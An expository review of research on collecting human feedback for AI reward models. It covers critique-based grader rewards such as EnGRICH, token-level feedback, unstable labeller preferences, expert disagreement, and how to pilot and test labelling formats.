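An all-or-nothing bonus discards most of the detail in a critique. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of it. The study used 60,000 pairs of replies, only 12,000 of which had human critiques.

A language model first turns each human critique into a list of key points. A second model learns to write such a list from the prompt and the two replies alone, so that it can also write lists for the other 48,000 pairs. A third compares the grader's critique with the list and counts the points that the grader covers correctly (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e). The score is

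q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The grader's reward is 1 + λq if it chooses the right reply and 0 otherwise. A grader that covers two of four key points, omits one and misstates one scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57. If it had omitted the misstated point instead, it would have scored 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission.

When every critique the grader writes for a pair ends in the wrong choice, all the rewards are 0 and give the training algorithm no way to rank the attempts. EnGRICH then shows the grader the key points and what it missed, without revealing the right answer, and lets it try again. If the new attempt ends in the correct choice, it replaces a failed one.

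The model that writes the lists also continues to be trained. On pairs without a human critique, it gets a higher reward when its lists give higher scores to critiques that end in the right choice.

The table shows each grader's average score across seven tests of how well it picks the better reply. RC-GRPO is an earlier method that rewards both correct choices and similarity to a human critique, so it can only use pairs that have a human critique.

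| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitate the human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward correct choices only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH beat training on correct choices alone by about three points with both models. In the same comparison, RM-NLHF had almost no advantage. Li and colleagues may not have used the best settings for this rival method, but the result suggests that its gains don't carry over easily to other models and data.

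Most of EnGRICH's advantage came from extending the human critiques to other pairs. When the researchers used key points only for the 12,000 pairs with critiques, Gemma averaged 67.4, the same as with correct choices alone. When they stopped training the model that writes the lists, Gemma averaged 66.7. The human critiques still mattered, because performance improved as the researchers used more of them, from zero up to 12,000.

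### Linking a comment to particular words

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH use explanations to train the grader. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to show a chatbot which parts of its reply were good or bad. An ordinary reward gives the whole reply one score, which doesn't directly show the chatbot which words raised or lowered it.

In Text2Grad, a labeller comments on a reply and then, based on the comment, lists its good and poor phrases. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, every token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. A reward model learns to write such comments and lists for new replies. Reinforcement learning then makes the good phrases more likely and the poor ones less likely.

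In the paracetamol reply, "two 500 mg tablets" might get +1 and "every four hours until the pain goes" −1, whereas a single low score for the whole reply would also discourage the correct dose. But the reply has no words to mark for the missing daily limit. The method can reward the limit only after the chatbot happens to include it in another reply.

The researchers used GPT-4o as the labeller in their main experiments. They tested the trained models on writing summaries (scored by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written summaries), programming problems, and AlpacaEval.

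| Training | Summaries | Programs that passed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per reply | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Marked phrases, without an explanation first | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Marked phrases, with an explanation first | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

Marking phrases without explaining them first worked less well than giving a single score on two of the three tests. Writing an explanation may have made GPT-4o mark the phrases more accurately, much as copying an excerpt improved people's judgements. The reward model may also have learned from the explanations themselves, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

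Wang and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with human feedback and got a ROUGE-L of 0.286. That is close to the result with GPT-4o's comments and better than the 0.262 from a single score, but the experiment covers only one kind of task.

### Letting labellers name what they are comparing

Labellers can also use their own words to define the question. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot attempting the same task twice. The labellers named criteria, such as speed or careful placement, and picked a winner on each instead of choosing the better attempt overall. If a robot moves toast with its fingers in one video, and uses a spatula but drops the toast in the other, it is hard to say which attempt is better overall but easy to say which is more hygienic.

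The reward model is a Bradley-Terry model that also takes the name of the criterion, c, as input:

P(A preferred to B on c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c))

Because the model reads the name as text, it can learn that "fast" and "speed" have similar meanings. The researchers then scored the recorded attempts on a set of the criteria and trained the robot to produce actions that match given scores. To get good behaviour, they asked for high scores.

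For the toast task, labellers made 1,477 judgements about 295 pairs and used 41 names for the criteria. Each judgement was about 50% faster than an overall choice, because people watched the videos once and then answered several questions. But with about five judgements per pair, each pair still took longer. The criteria also changed as the robot improved. As it learned to fold shorts, labellers first looked at whether it made each fold, and later at wrinkles and alignment. Designers who wrote a fixed list at the start might have missed these problems.

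On four tasks with a real robot, the method's average result was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's. Some of this gain may come from collecting more judgements per pair. In a simulation that matched the number of judgements, the robot put objects in the right places 84% of the time with the method and 79% with overall choices, a difference within the margin of error. In another simulated task, placing a nut quickly on the correct peg, the method's throughput was 63% higher, so the number of judgements doesn't explain all of its advantage.

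How the robot learned from the labels also mattered. When Torne and colleagues averaged the criteria into one score and used a different training algorithm, the robot succeeded in only 18% of attempts at the object task.

### Why full justifications lowered one model's score

HelpSteer2-Preference reports that a model that wrote a full justification before choosing scored lower on RewardBench (88.1) than one trained to state only the choice (90.0).

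The training method is a likely cause. The usual language-model loss rewards a model for reproducing the labeller's exact words. If a justification has 80 tokens and the choice has two, the choice supplies about 2% of the terms in the loss. The loss also gives little credit for "doesn't cap the dose" when the labeller wrote "no daily limit". RM-NLHF and EnGRICH compare the meaning of the critiques instead, and give no reward if the choice is wrong.

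The EnGRICH experiments support this explanation. Imitating the 12,000 human critiques produced average scores of 61.4 and 65.2. RC-GRPO, which used the same critiques as part of a reward, reached 65.9 and 66.6. It also rewarded correct choices directly, which may account for some of the difference.

But imitation worked well for AIMS. Its descriptions were short, and all answered the same question, which bears directly on the label. An open-ended justification can mention the tone, the length or a spelling mistake, and the model has to learn to reproduce all of it. Imitation may therefore suit short answers to a specific question but not long critiques.

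The reasons may also have differed in quality. A reason such as "more helpful" only repeats the label, and a long list of minor complaints can hide the main fault. In the RM-NLHF tests, leaving out minor complaints raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy at judging critiques from 78% to 86%, but it didn't help the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The human critiques used in both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH came from a later dataset, HelpSteer3, and may have been more useful than the earlier justifications.

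Labellers may also choose on a general impression and make up a reason afterwards. Someone who prefers a reply for its friendly tone might write that it is more accurate, and a model trained on this explanation would learn to associate friendliness with accuracy. None of these experiments compared people who wrote the reason before choosing with people who wrote it afterwards, so they don't show how common this is.

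A reason the labeller thought of only after choosing can still be useful if it is true. If a reply leaves out the daily limit, a grader can learn to look for that fault even if the labeller noticed it only when asked for an explanation. A reviewer can check whether the limit is missing, but can't tell from the explanation whether that was why the labeller chose the other reply.

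## Does a labeller's answer reflect a settled judgement?

Labellers can make up a choice as well as the reason for it. Someone with no view on how a chatbot should greet people will still give the greeting a score if the task requires one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers put great effort into combining labellers' answers and very little into checking whether those answers express preferences. They expect few problems when one reply is clearly better than another, and more when the question is about values, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

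### Answers without opinions

The argument draws on survey research that began with Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *Nonattitudes* (1981), a review of the debate, Smith reports that the correlation between people's answers two years apart was only 0.3 to 0.5. Yet the totals on each side hardly changed, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well.

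Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and picked a side at random. With two sides, half of these people will switch between surveys by chance. So if 20% of people switch, 40% were guessing, and half of the guessers look like people with steady views. This model predicted the third survey's results almost perfectly on one question and came close on the others.

Other researchers reanalysed the same surveys and blamed the questions. One of them, Christopher Achen, argued that people's views were stable but that vague questions measured them badly. The difference matters when designing a labelling task, because better wording can only bring out a view that people already hold.

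Smith thinks both sides drew the line too sharply, since many people have weak or confused views. But there is good evidence that some people give opinions on things they know little about. Offering "don't know" as an option in a survey typically raises the share of people who give that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one local survey, between 14% and 47% of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the issue. A labeller who doesn't know the daily limit for paracetamol can rate the reply to the man with the sore back as easily as one who does.

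People may also form a preference only when asked for one. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) bases this view on experiments in which two supposedly equivalent ways of asking produced different rankings of the same options. For example, people may choose one option but give a higher number to the other. Such preferences can be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision, but the shift had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

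A preference formed on the spot can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a labeller who prefers reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that a developer can reasonably train on that preference. The answer becomes a problem when it depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the prompt or which reply came first.

### Four kinds of answer

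Ghafouri and colleagues sort labellers' answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | What the labeller does | Typical sign | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | Very different scores for the same item on different days | Drop the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Scores that change with the wording | Ask about specific qualities, and interpret the answer with caution |
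| Measurement artefact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | Scores that change with the order, or high scores for obvious failures | Fix the question or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Similar scores whatever the day, wording or order | Train on it |

To test for non-attitudes, a team can measure test-retest consistency by repeating some items later and counting how many get a similar score, which might mean within 15 points on a 100-point scale. It can test for constructed preferences by comparing answers to two wordings of the same item, and for order effects by swapping the position of two replies. It can also check whether a labeller takes a consistent position on several items about the same value.

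The researchers treat a repeat rate of about 50% on yes/no questions as a sign of guessing, which is right only if both answers are equally common. When one answer is rare, people who guess still repeat most of their answers, so the researchers need to correct for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

The tests don't fully separate the four kinds either. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences both produce unstable answers, so the researchers also consider the content and ask whether anyone could have a reason to prefer one score to another.

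None of these tests can detect a labeller who consistently misreads the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can give the same score every time, whatever the wording or order. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, and a developer might respond by building a chatbot that adapts to each user, when a clearer question would have been enough. To find such misreadings, a team has to compare how different groups answer particular items, or ask labellers how they understood the question.

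### Why guesses don't cancel out

Random answers distort the labels when one answer is rare, even in a large dataset. Suppose 5% of replies are harmful, and labellers judge 80% of replies correctly and toss a coin for the rest. They will label 14% of the replies harmful (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%), and about two-thirds of those will actually be harmless.

With many labellers per reply, a majority vote would remove most of these errors. But when each item has only one label, the reward model's training data don't show which labels were guesses.

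### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In the first, PRISM, people talked to chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

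They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In one constructed-preference case, a person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. In one artefact case, the reply merely repeated the user's words, and one person scored it 47 and then 1.

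These cases show that such instability exists but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. To estimate that, a team would also need to know how many identical replies people scored consistently. In a wider count, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%), but only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical replies, and people may have good reasons to score different replies differently.

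The classification is also partly circular, because the researchers used the type of content to help decide which category each case belonged to. They then found that all 18 cases involving greetings and other routine messages were non-attitudes, and took this as evidence that their categories are meaningful.

### Two prompts about a reactor

In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The screen showed a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about child trafficking as an example of 100. Labellers used their own values to place everything in between.

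Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where someone had rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help running a nuclear reactor dangerously.

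The result depends heavily on the pair of prompts. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, but only 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others might disagree. One reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal. People rated the first prompt 15 points higher on average. In the pair about apps, only one prompt specifies that nobody will exploit the weaknesses. Some labellers may have been responding to these differences in meaning.

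The comparison also lacks a baseline. Some people would probably have changed their rating by 30 points if they had seen exactly the same prompt again, so the wording can't account for all of the 16.7%. And PluriHarms has unusually many borderline prompts, because Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so labellers may be steadier on ordinary data.

### Dropping the least consistent labellers

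Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculating

(variance of a labeller's ratings within a theme) / (average variance of the same number of that labeller's ratings, picked at random)

A ratio near 1 means that a labeller's ratings vary as much within the theme as across all the prompts. The researchers regard this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. However, Li and colleagues deliberately made some prompts within a theme more harmful than others. A careful labeller might rate five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, a variance of 800. Another might rate them 80, 90, 90, 90 and 100, a variance of 40. If random sets of each person's ratings have an average variance of 800, the first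 labeller's ratio is 1 and the second's is 0.05. Researchers using this measure would class the first labeller as unreliable for noticing differences that the dataset was designed to contain.

This could also help explain why the more consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistent labellers are more permissive, but people who rate nearly everything in a theme as very harmful will also look consistent.

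The researchers repeatedly drew five labellers per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the labellers changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published 18.6% seems to combine both changes. Because so many of the prompts were borderline, using even a random half of the labellers might have changed some verdicts, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

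They also didn't train a model on the filtered labels, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering would improve a model. Requiring a stricter majority doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate.

### Inattention and noise

A simpler explanation for many of the unstable scores is that labellers weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among labellers who pass attention checks, but give no figures. Inattention is a plausible cause of the three scores for "Hello", and the remedy would then be shorter sessions or better pay rather than a new theory of what labellers want.

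Another objection is that statisticians can already handle noisy answers by using a model to estimate how reliable each labeller is and how difficult each item is, then weighting the answers accordingly. The researchers agree that such models could fit the data, but argue that they would hide the reason for the noise. The team needs to know the reason because it should discard the answer if the labeller has no view, but ask again in a different way if the wording swayed the labeller. It can't tell which to do from a single reliability score.

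Repeating items is at least cheap. In the researchers' example, five people each label 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 and gives each labeller 100 repeats, well above the 15 to 20 the researchers recommend. They advise leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't just remember their first answer.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

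Even experts with settled views may not give a developer a single answer to learn from. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four chatbots to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with every point on each scale described in writing. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

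The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 means poor agreement.

| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Practical and encouraging advice | 0.27 | 0.53 |
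| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal people than about replies on ADHD. Their ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small, and disagreement was just as high for replies about hallucinations.

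Agreement was worst on boundaries, which covered whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear and recommended professional help. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Psychiatrist A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank the replies in opposite orders. If one person always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2, alpha is about −1, although neither has ranked any reply above another.

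In interviews after the rating, C explained that a reply needed to explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists also had different general priorities. A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, B whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and C whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects principled differences between clinicians, and that further training or discussion would not resolve it.

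Random error can't explain the gap on boundaries, but the design of the question also contributed to it. The description of a 2 was "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two faults. Many replies apparently had no disclaimer but did not overstep, and the scale had no obvious score for them. A 4 required a "clear role statement", so C may have been following the instructions more literally than A. Two yes/no questions, one on whether a reply contained a disclaimer and one on whether it recommended professional care, would have separated the facts from the principle. The psychiatrists could probably have agreed on the facts, even if they still disagreed about whether the reply needed a disclaimer.

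Other parts of the evidence for principled disagreement are weaker. Each psychiatrist rated each reply once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The researchers also argue that C had a coherent outlook because C saw the replies as both less adequate and more harmful. But on their harm scales a 5 means no harm, and C's averages were 4.73 and 4.78, so C saw very little harm if C used the scales as written.

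Whatever causes the disagreement, averaging the ratings can produce a label that nobody meant. If psychiatrist A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. On this scale, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist gave that judgement. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping the ratings from each approach separate, and sending the most disputed replies to a person for review.

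### What the developer wants from the labeller

If a labeller has no settled view, how much that matters depends on why the developer is asking. The table applies the three roles Coyne distinguishes to different questions, with separate rows for evidence about facts and evidence about a community.

| Role | Example question | Who should answer | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Does our policy allow this reply? | People who apply the policy as its designers would | Treat it as error, and let the designers overrule the labellers |
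| Evidence about facts | Is this dose safe? | People with the relevant expertise | Usually settle on one answer |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this joke offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | Should the chatbot be able to take sides on this political issue? | A random, representative group | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

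A labeller who applies a company's policy doesn't need a personal opinion. If the policy covers the case, a narrow yes/no question is enough, and an inconsistent answer is a mistake the designers can correct. Judging whether a dose is correct takes knowledge the labeller may not have, so the question should offer "don't know" as an option.

Answers from people who have no opinion do the most damage in the last two rows, because the developer presents the answers as the public's view. An option such as "no opinion" is therefore particularly important there. Removing people who disagree with the majority would misrepresent the public, but removing answers that people can't repeat might not. Ghafouri and colleagues' tests are useful here because they look for inconsistency in one person's answers rather than disagreement between people.

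Developers often leave the labeller's role unclear. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they chose labellers partly for agreeing with them. But their instructions told labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose idea of harmless to use. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why labellers so often disagree, since some will apply the company's standard and others their own. In a 2022 project, by contrast, Anthropic mostly let its labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

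Coyne also warns that a company may call its labellers independent while keeping control of the results, and so appear to share responsibility for harm with people who had little say. To avoid confusing the roles, Coyne recommends splitting broad qualities such as harmlessness into parts and choosing the labellers, wording and method of combining answers separately for each part.

On the scale for boundaries, the psychiatrists have to answer three different questions with a single rating from 1 to 5. The first is whether a reply contains a disclaimer, which any careful reader can check. The second is whether disclaimers protect vulnerable people, which is a question for research that three psychiatrists' ratings of single replies can't answer. The third is whether the chatbot should always include one, which is a decision for the developer or, if the developer is willing to be bound by the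 answer, for a representative group of the public.

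## How do teams find a format that labellers answer consistently?

The three psychiatrists read the scale for boundaries differently, but this emerged only in interviews after they had finished rating. A team can find many such problems earlier, while they are easy to fix, by interviewing a few labellers and trying more than one format.

*Thomson* (2026), a developers' report on training AI models, cites an analysis in which 77% of labelling guidelines from major language-technology conferences had at least one of eight recurring faults. These faults included ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and unaddressed edge cases.

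### The cycle step by step

Suppose a developer wants to train a filter that holds back dangerous replies about medicines. The team could develop its question as follows:

1. Write down the decision that the label must support and whose judgement it stands for. Here the decision is whether to hold a reply back, and the standard is a pharmacist's judgement.
2. Draft at least two formats, such as a harm rating from 1 to 5 and the three yes/no questions about the daily limit, other medicines and seeing a doctor.
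3. Watch a few people answer each draft and ask them what they are thinking.
4. Assign labellers to the formats at random, and give every group the same items.
5. Show each labeller some of the items again later.
6. Read the items on which labellers disagree, and find out why.
7. Revise the question, then test it on new items with people who haven't seen the earlier drafts.

Many teams refine one format without testing others. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the traditional routine, in which several people label the same documents and the team measures their agreement and refines the guidelines. If the labels from people who join later don't match a set of reference labels closely enough, the team retrains those people or, preferably, refines the guidelines again. This routine can improve a format, but it doesn't show the team what labels another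 format would have produced.

Preparation takes a noticeable share of the budget. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a chatbot test that covers mental health, researchers spent 40 hours on calibrating experts and writing the manual, 15 on training reviewers, and 163 on the main labelling. The first two stages took a quarter of the hours and 38% of the $10,528 cost.

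### Listening to people answer

Survey researchers test a draft question with cognitive interviews, in which a few people answer it and explain how they understood it and reached their answer. Often they think aloud as they go. Eckman and colleagues divide answering into four steps, and a labeller can go wrong at any of them. With the paracetamol reply, the problems might be these:

| Step | What the labeller does | What an interview might reveal |
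|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Understands the question and the options | "I thought harmful meant rude." |
| Retrieval | Recalls the relevant facts | "I don't know how many tablets are safe." |
| Integration | Combines them into a judgement | "It leaves out the limit, but it sounds caring." |
| Mapping | Fits the judgement to an option | "It's bad, but is that a 3 or a 4?" |

All four labellers might choose a 2 or a 3, and the team couldn't tell from the ratings that each needs a different fix. The first needs a clearer word, the second needs to see the daily limit on the screen, the third needs a narrower question, and the fourth needs a description of each point on the scale.

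Interviews can change a questionnaire a good deal. For *PREVis* (2024), a questionnaire about how readable charts are, researchers interviewed 11 people and revised the wording between rounds. They dropped 11 items and replaced "cluttered" with two clearer terms, "crowded" and "messy". Researchers at Google tested survey questions about AI coding tools in two rounds, the second with eight software engineers (*Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*, 2025).

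The method also works for labelling tasks. In *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018), seven people recorded themselves talking through the task of marking up privacy policies. The researchers rewrote the instructions that had confused these people, then opened the task to online workers.

Seven interviews are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a wording confuses one labeller in three, there is a 94% chance that it will confuse at least one of the seven people interviewed. If it confuses one in ten, the chance is 52%.

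Eckman and colleagues recommend such testing for labelling instructions, followed by a small launch to check response times and how often people answer "don't know". They base this on experience with surveys and don't report an experiment in which interviews improved labels or models. They also suggest writing for an eighth-grade reading level (ages 13 to 14) and putting definitions in the question itself, because survey respondents often ignore links. In a 2025 talk, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman repeats the advice to test both the instructions and the screen.

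*ChatGPTest* (2024) proposes asking a language model to criticise a draft before people test it, which may save a round or two of revision. But if the model has learned the dose limit, its criticism may not mention that labellers need to know the limit to answer the question.

### Comparing formats on the same items

Interviews reveal why a question confuses people, but not how much the labels would change with another format. Survey researchers measure this with a split-sample test, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of a question. Kern and colleagues used this design to compare their five layouts. If a team instead gives the rating scale to its staff and the yes/no questions to online workers, it can't tell how much of the difference in labels comes from the format and how much from the people.

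*SurveyMan* (2014) describes a program that runs many versions of a survey at once. It randomises the survey differently for each person, then looks for effects of question order and wording. It also reports where people give up and who seems to answer at random.

Teams can test other parts of the screen in the same way, including suggestions from an AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five people labelled each of 200 quotations under each of four conditions. One condition had no suggestions. The others had suggested labels without a source, the same labels marked as coming from an AI, and suggestions highlighted in colour. The condition without suggestions matters most because it shows which labels people would have chosen on their own.

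### How many items a pilot needs

Suppose labellers agree on 70% of 50 items with the first format and on 78% of another 50 with the second. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 50) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to +25 points, so the second format could easily be worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, the team would need about 470 items per format.

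Using the same 50 items for both formats helps, because an item that is hard in one format is usually hard in the other. Suppose labellers agree on 33 items in both formats, two in the first format only, six in the second only, and nine in neither. The totals are again 70% and 78%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 5.5 points. The difference could still be due to chance, but about 190 items would now be enough to detect it, instead of 470.

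These figures treat every item as separate evidence, which is too optimistic if only two or three people test each format. One unusually strict person would affect all 50 items. Kern and colleagues had about 180 people per layout, and their significance tests accounted for the similarity among answers from the same person.

A team that runs repeated pilots can also reach its agreement target by luck. Suppose it revises its question, tests each version on 50 new items, and stops when agreement reaches 78%. If true agreement stays at 70% throughout, each round has a 14% chance of reaching the target, and the chance of reaching it within five rounds is 53%. The team should therefore run one more test after it stops revising and report only that result.

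A small pilot is still useful for finding large problems. If 40 of 50 labellers never use the middle of a scale, the team can see that without a significance test.

### From symptom to cause

Agreement statistics show that something is wrong but not what. The table gives common symptoms and how a team might investigate them.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only at the extremes | The items fall into two clear groups, or labellers can't tell the middle points apart | Add borderline items and ask what a 3 would look like | Use a yes/no question, or describe the middle points |
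| One category never used | The pilot has no such items, or another category seems to cover them | Add items that clearly belong in it | Rewrite the category, or merge it if the decision doesn't need it |
| High agreement but few positives | Labellers agree mainly on obviously harmless items | Count how many of one labeller's flags another labeller matches | Add more items that are likely to be harmful |
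| Labellers repeat their own answers but disagree with each other | They understand the question differently, or hold different views | Ask them to explain the same few items | Clarify the question, or decide whose view the label should represent |
| Labellers contradict their own earlier answers | They are tired, lack information or have no view | Look at time per item and position in the session | Shorten sessions, supply the facts, or offer "don't know" |

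Offering a "don't know" option may have little downside. Eckman and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of labellers chose it in the 2022 tweet experiment, and that adding it didn't change the overall distribution of labels. More labellers may need it in harder tasks.

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of bad labels, each of which could affect the paracetamol reply:

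- Error: the labeller misses the sentence about the dose.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't say whether "follow the leaflet" counts as stating a limit.
- Impossibility: the safe dose depends on the man's liver, and the conversation doesn't mention it.
- Subjectivity: labellers differ over how much risk is acceptable.
- Identity: the developer wanted pharmacists' opinions, but the labeller isn't a pharmacist.

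Retraining labellers helps only when they disagree because of mistakes. In a 2025 study, however, managers treated all low agreement as labeller error, rejected the work of large numbers of people and refused to pay them. An option such as "there isn't enough information to judge" helps teams tell whether an item is impossible to judge or the instructions are ambiguous.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises reading the cases where an AI labeller and the reference labels differ, partly because the person who wrote the reference may have made a mistake. If the AI labeller has misunderstood the task, the guide suggests adding a counterexample to the instructions and rerunning the whole test.

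However, Eckman and colleagues note that labellers rely too heavily on examples, and that survey respondents who see only common examples tend to forget less common cases. If every example of a dangerous reply contains an overdose, labellers may overlook a reply that recommends a normally safe dose of a drug to someone who is allergic to it.

### IntelliAsk moves from five points to two

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, document a team that changed its format after a pilot. They wanted to train a model to ask good questions about scientific papers. The labellers, who were the researchers themselves, first rated questions from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

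- Effort: whether answering takes real thought.
- Evidence: whether specific content from the paper supports the question.
- Grounding: whether the question is about this paper and couldn't be asked of almost any other.

When one team had finished a quarter of its labelling, over 85% of the ratings were a 1 or a 5. The team replaced each scale with a yes/no question to reduce ambiguity and keep the labels consistent.

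The change was reasonable, because a scale that people use as a yes/no question adds little detail. But the pilot doesn't show why labellers avoided the middle. The questions may really have been either good or bad, or the labellers may not have known what a 3 meant. Fewer than 15% of the ratings fell in between, and these may have marked borderline cases, which the new format forces to one side.

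It is also unclear whether agreement improved. Sharma and colleagues describe agreement on the yes/no labels as high, but they give no figure for the five-point scale and didn't test both formats on the same questions. They could have noticed the pattern much sooner, because with 50 independent ratings the standard error of an 85% share is only 5 percentage points.

### What developers have reported about their instructions

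Over its early papers, OpenAI changed both the question it asked labellers and its relationship with them. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. Ratings could provide more information per label, but the researchers found it hard to judge how well each labeller was doing. They switched to asking which of four texts was best. Labellers chose the same text as the researchers 44% of the time when judging sentiment and 38% when judging summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% expected by chance in both cases.

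The instructions also didn't tell labellers to penalise copying. The trained summarisers copied whole sentences from the original text, and labellers liked these summaries. Higher agreement wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the question didn't cover copying.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had labellers compare two summaries at a time, and they agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% with two options, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which came from a different number of options. After a rough correction for chance, agreement on summaries rose from 0.17 in the earlier work to 0.46 in 2020, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the increase may have come about because the 2020 researchers left out comparisons where the labeller or the researcher had no preference.

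*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) often had a second labeller comment in detail on the first one's work, and the first labeller could reply. Labellers could also send the researchers feedback over Slack. This is an easy way to find ambiguous instructions during the main work, when interviews are over.

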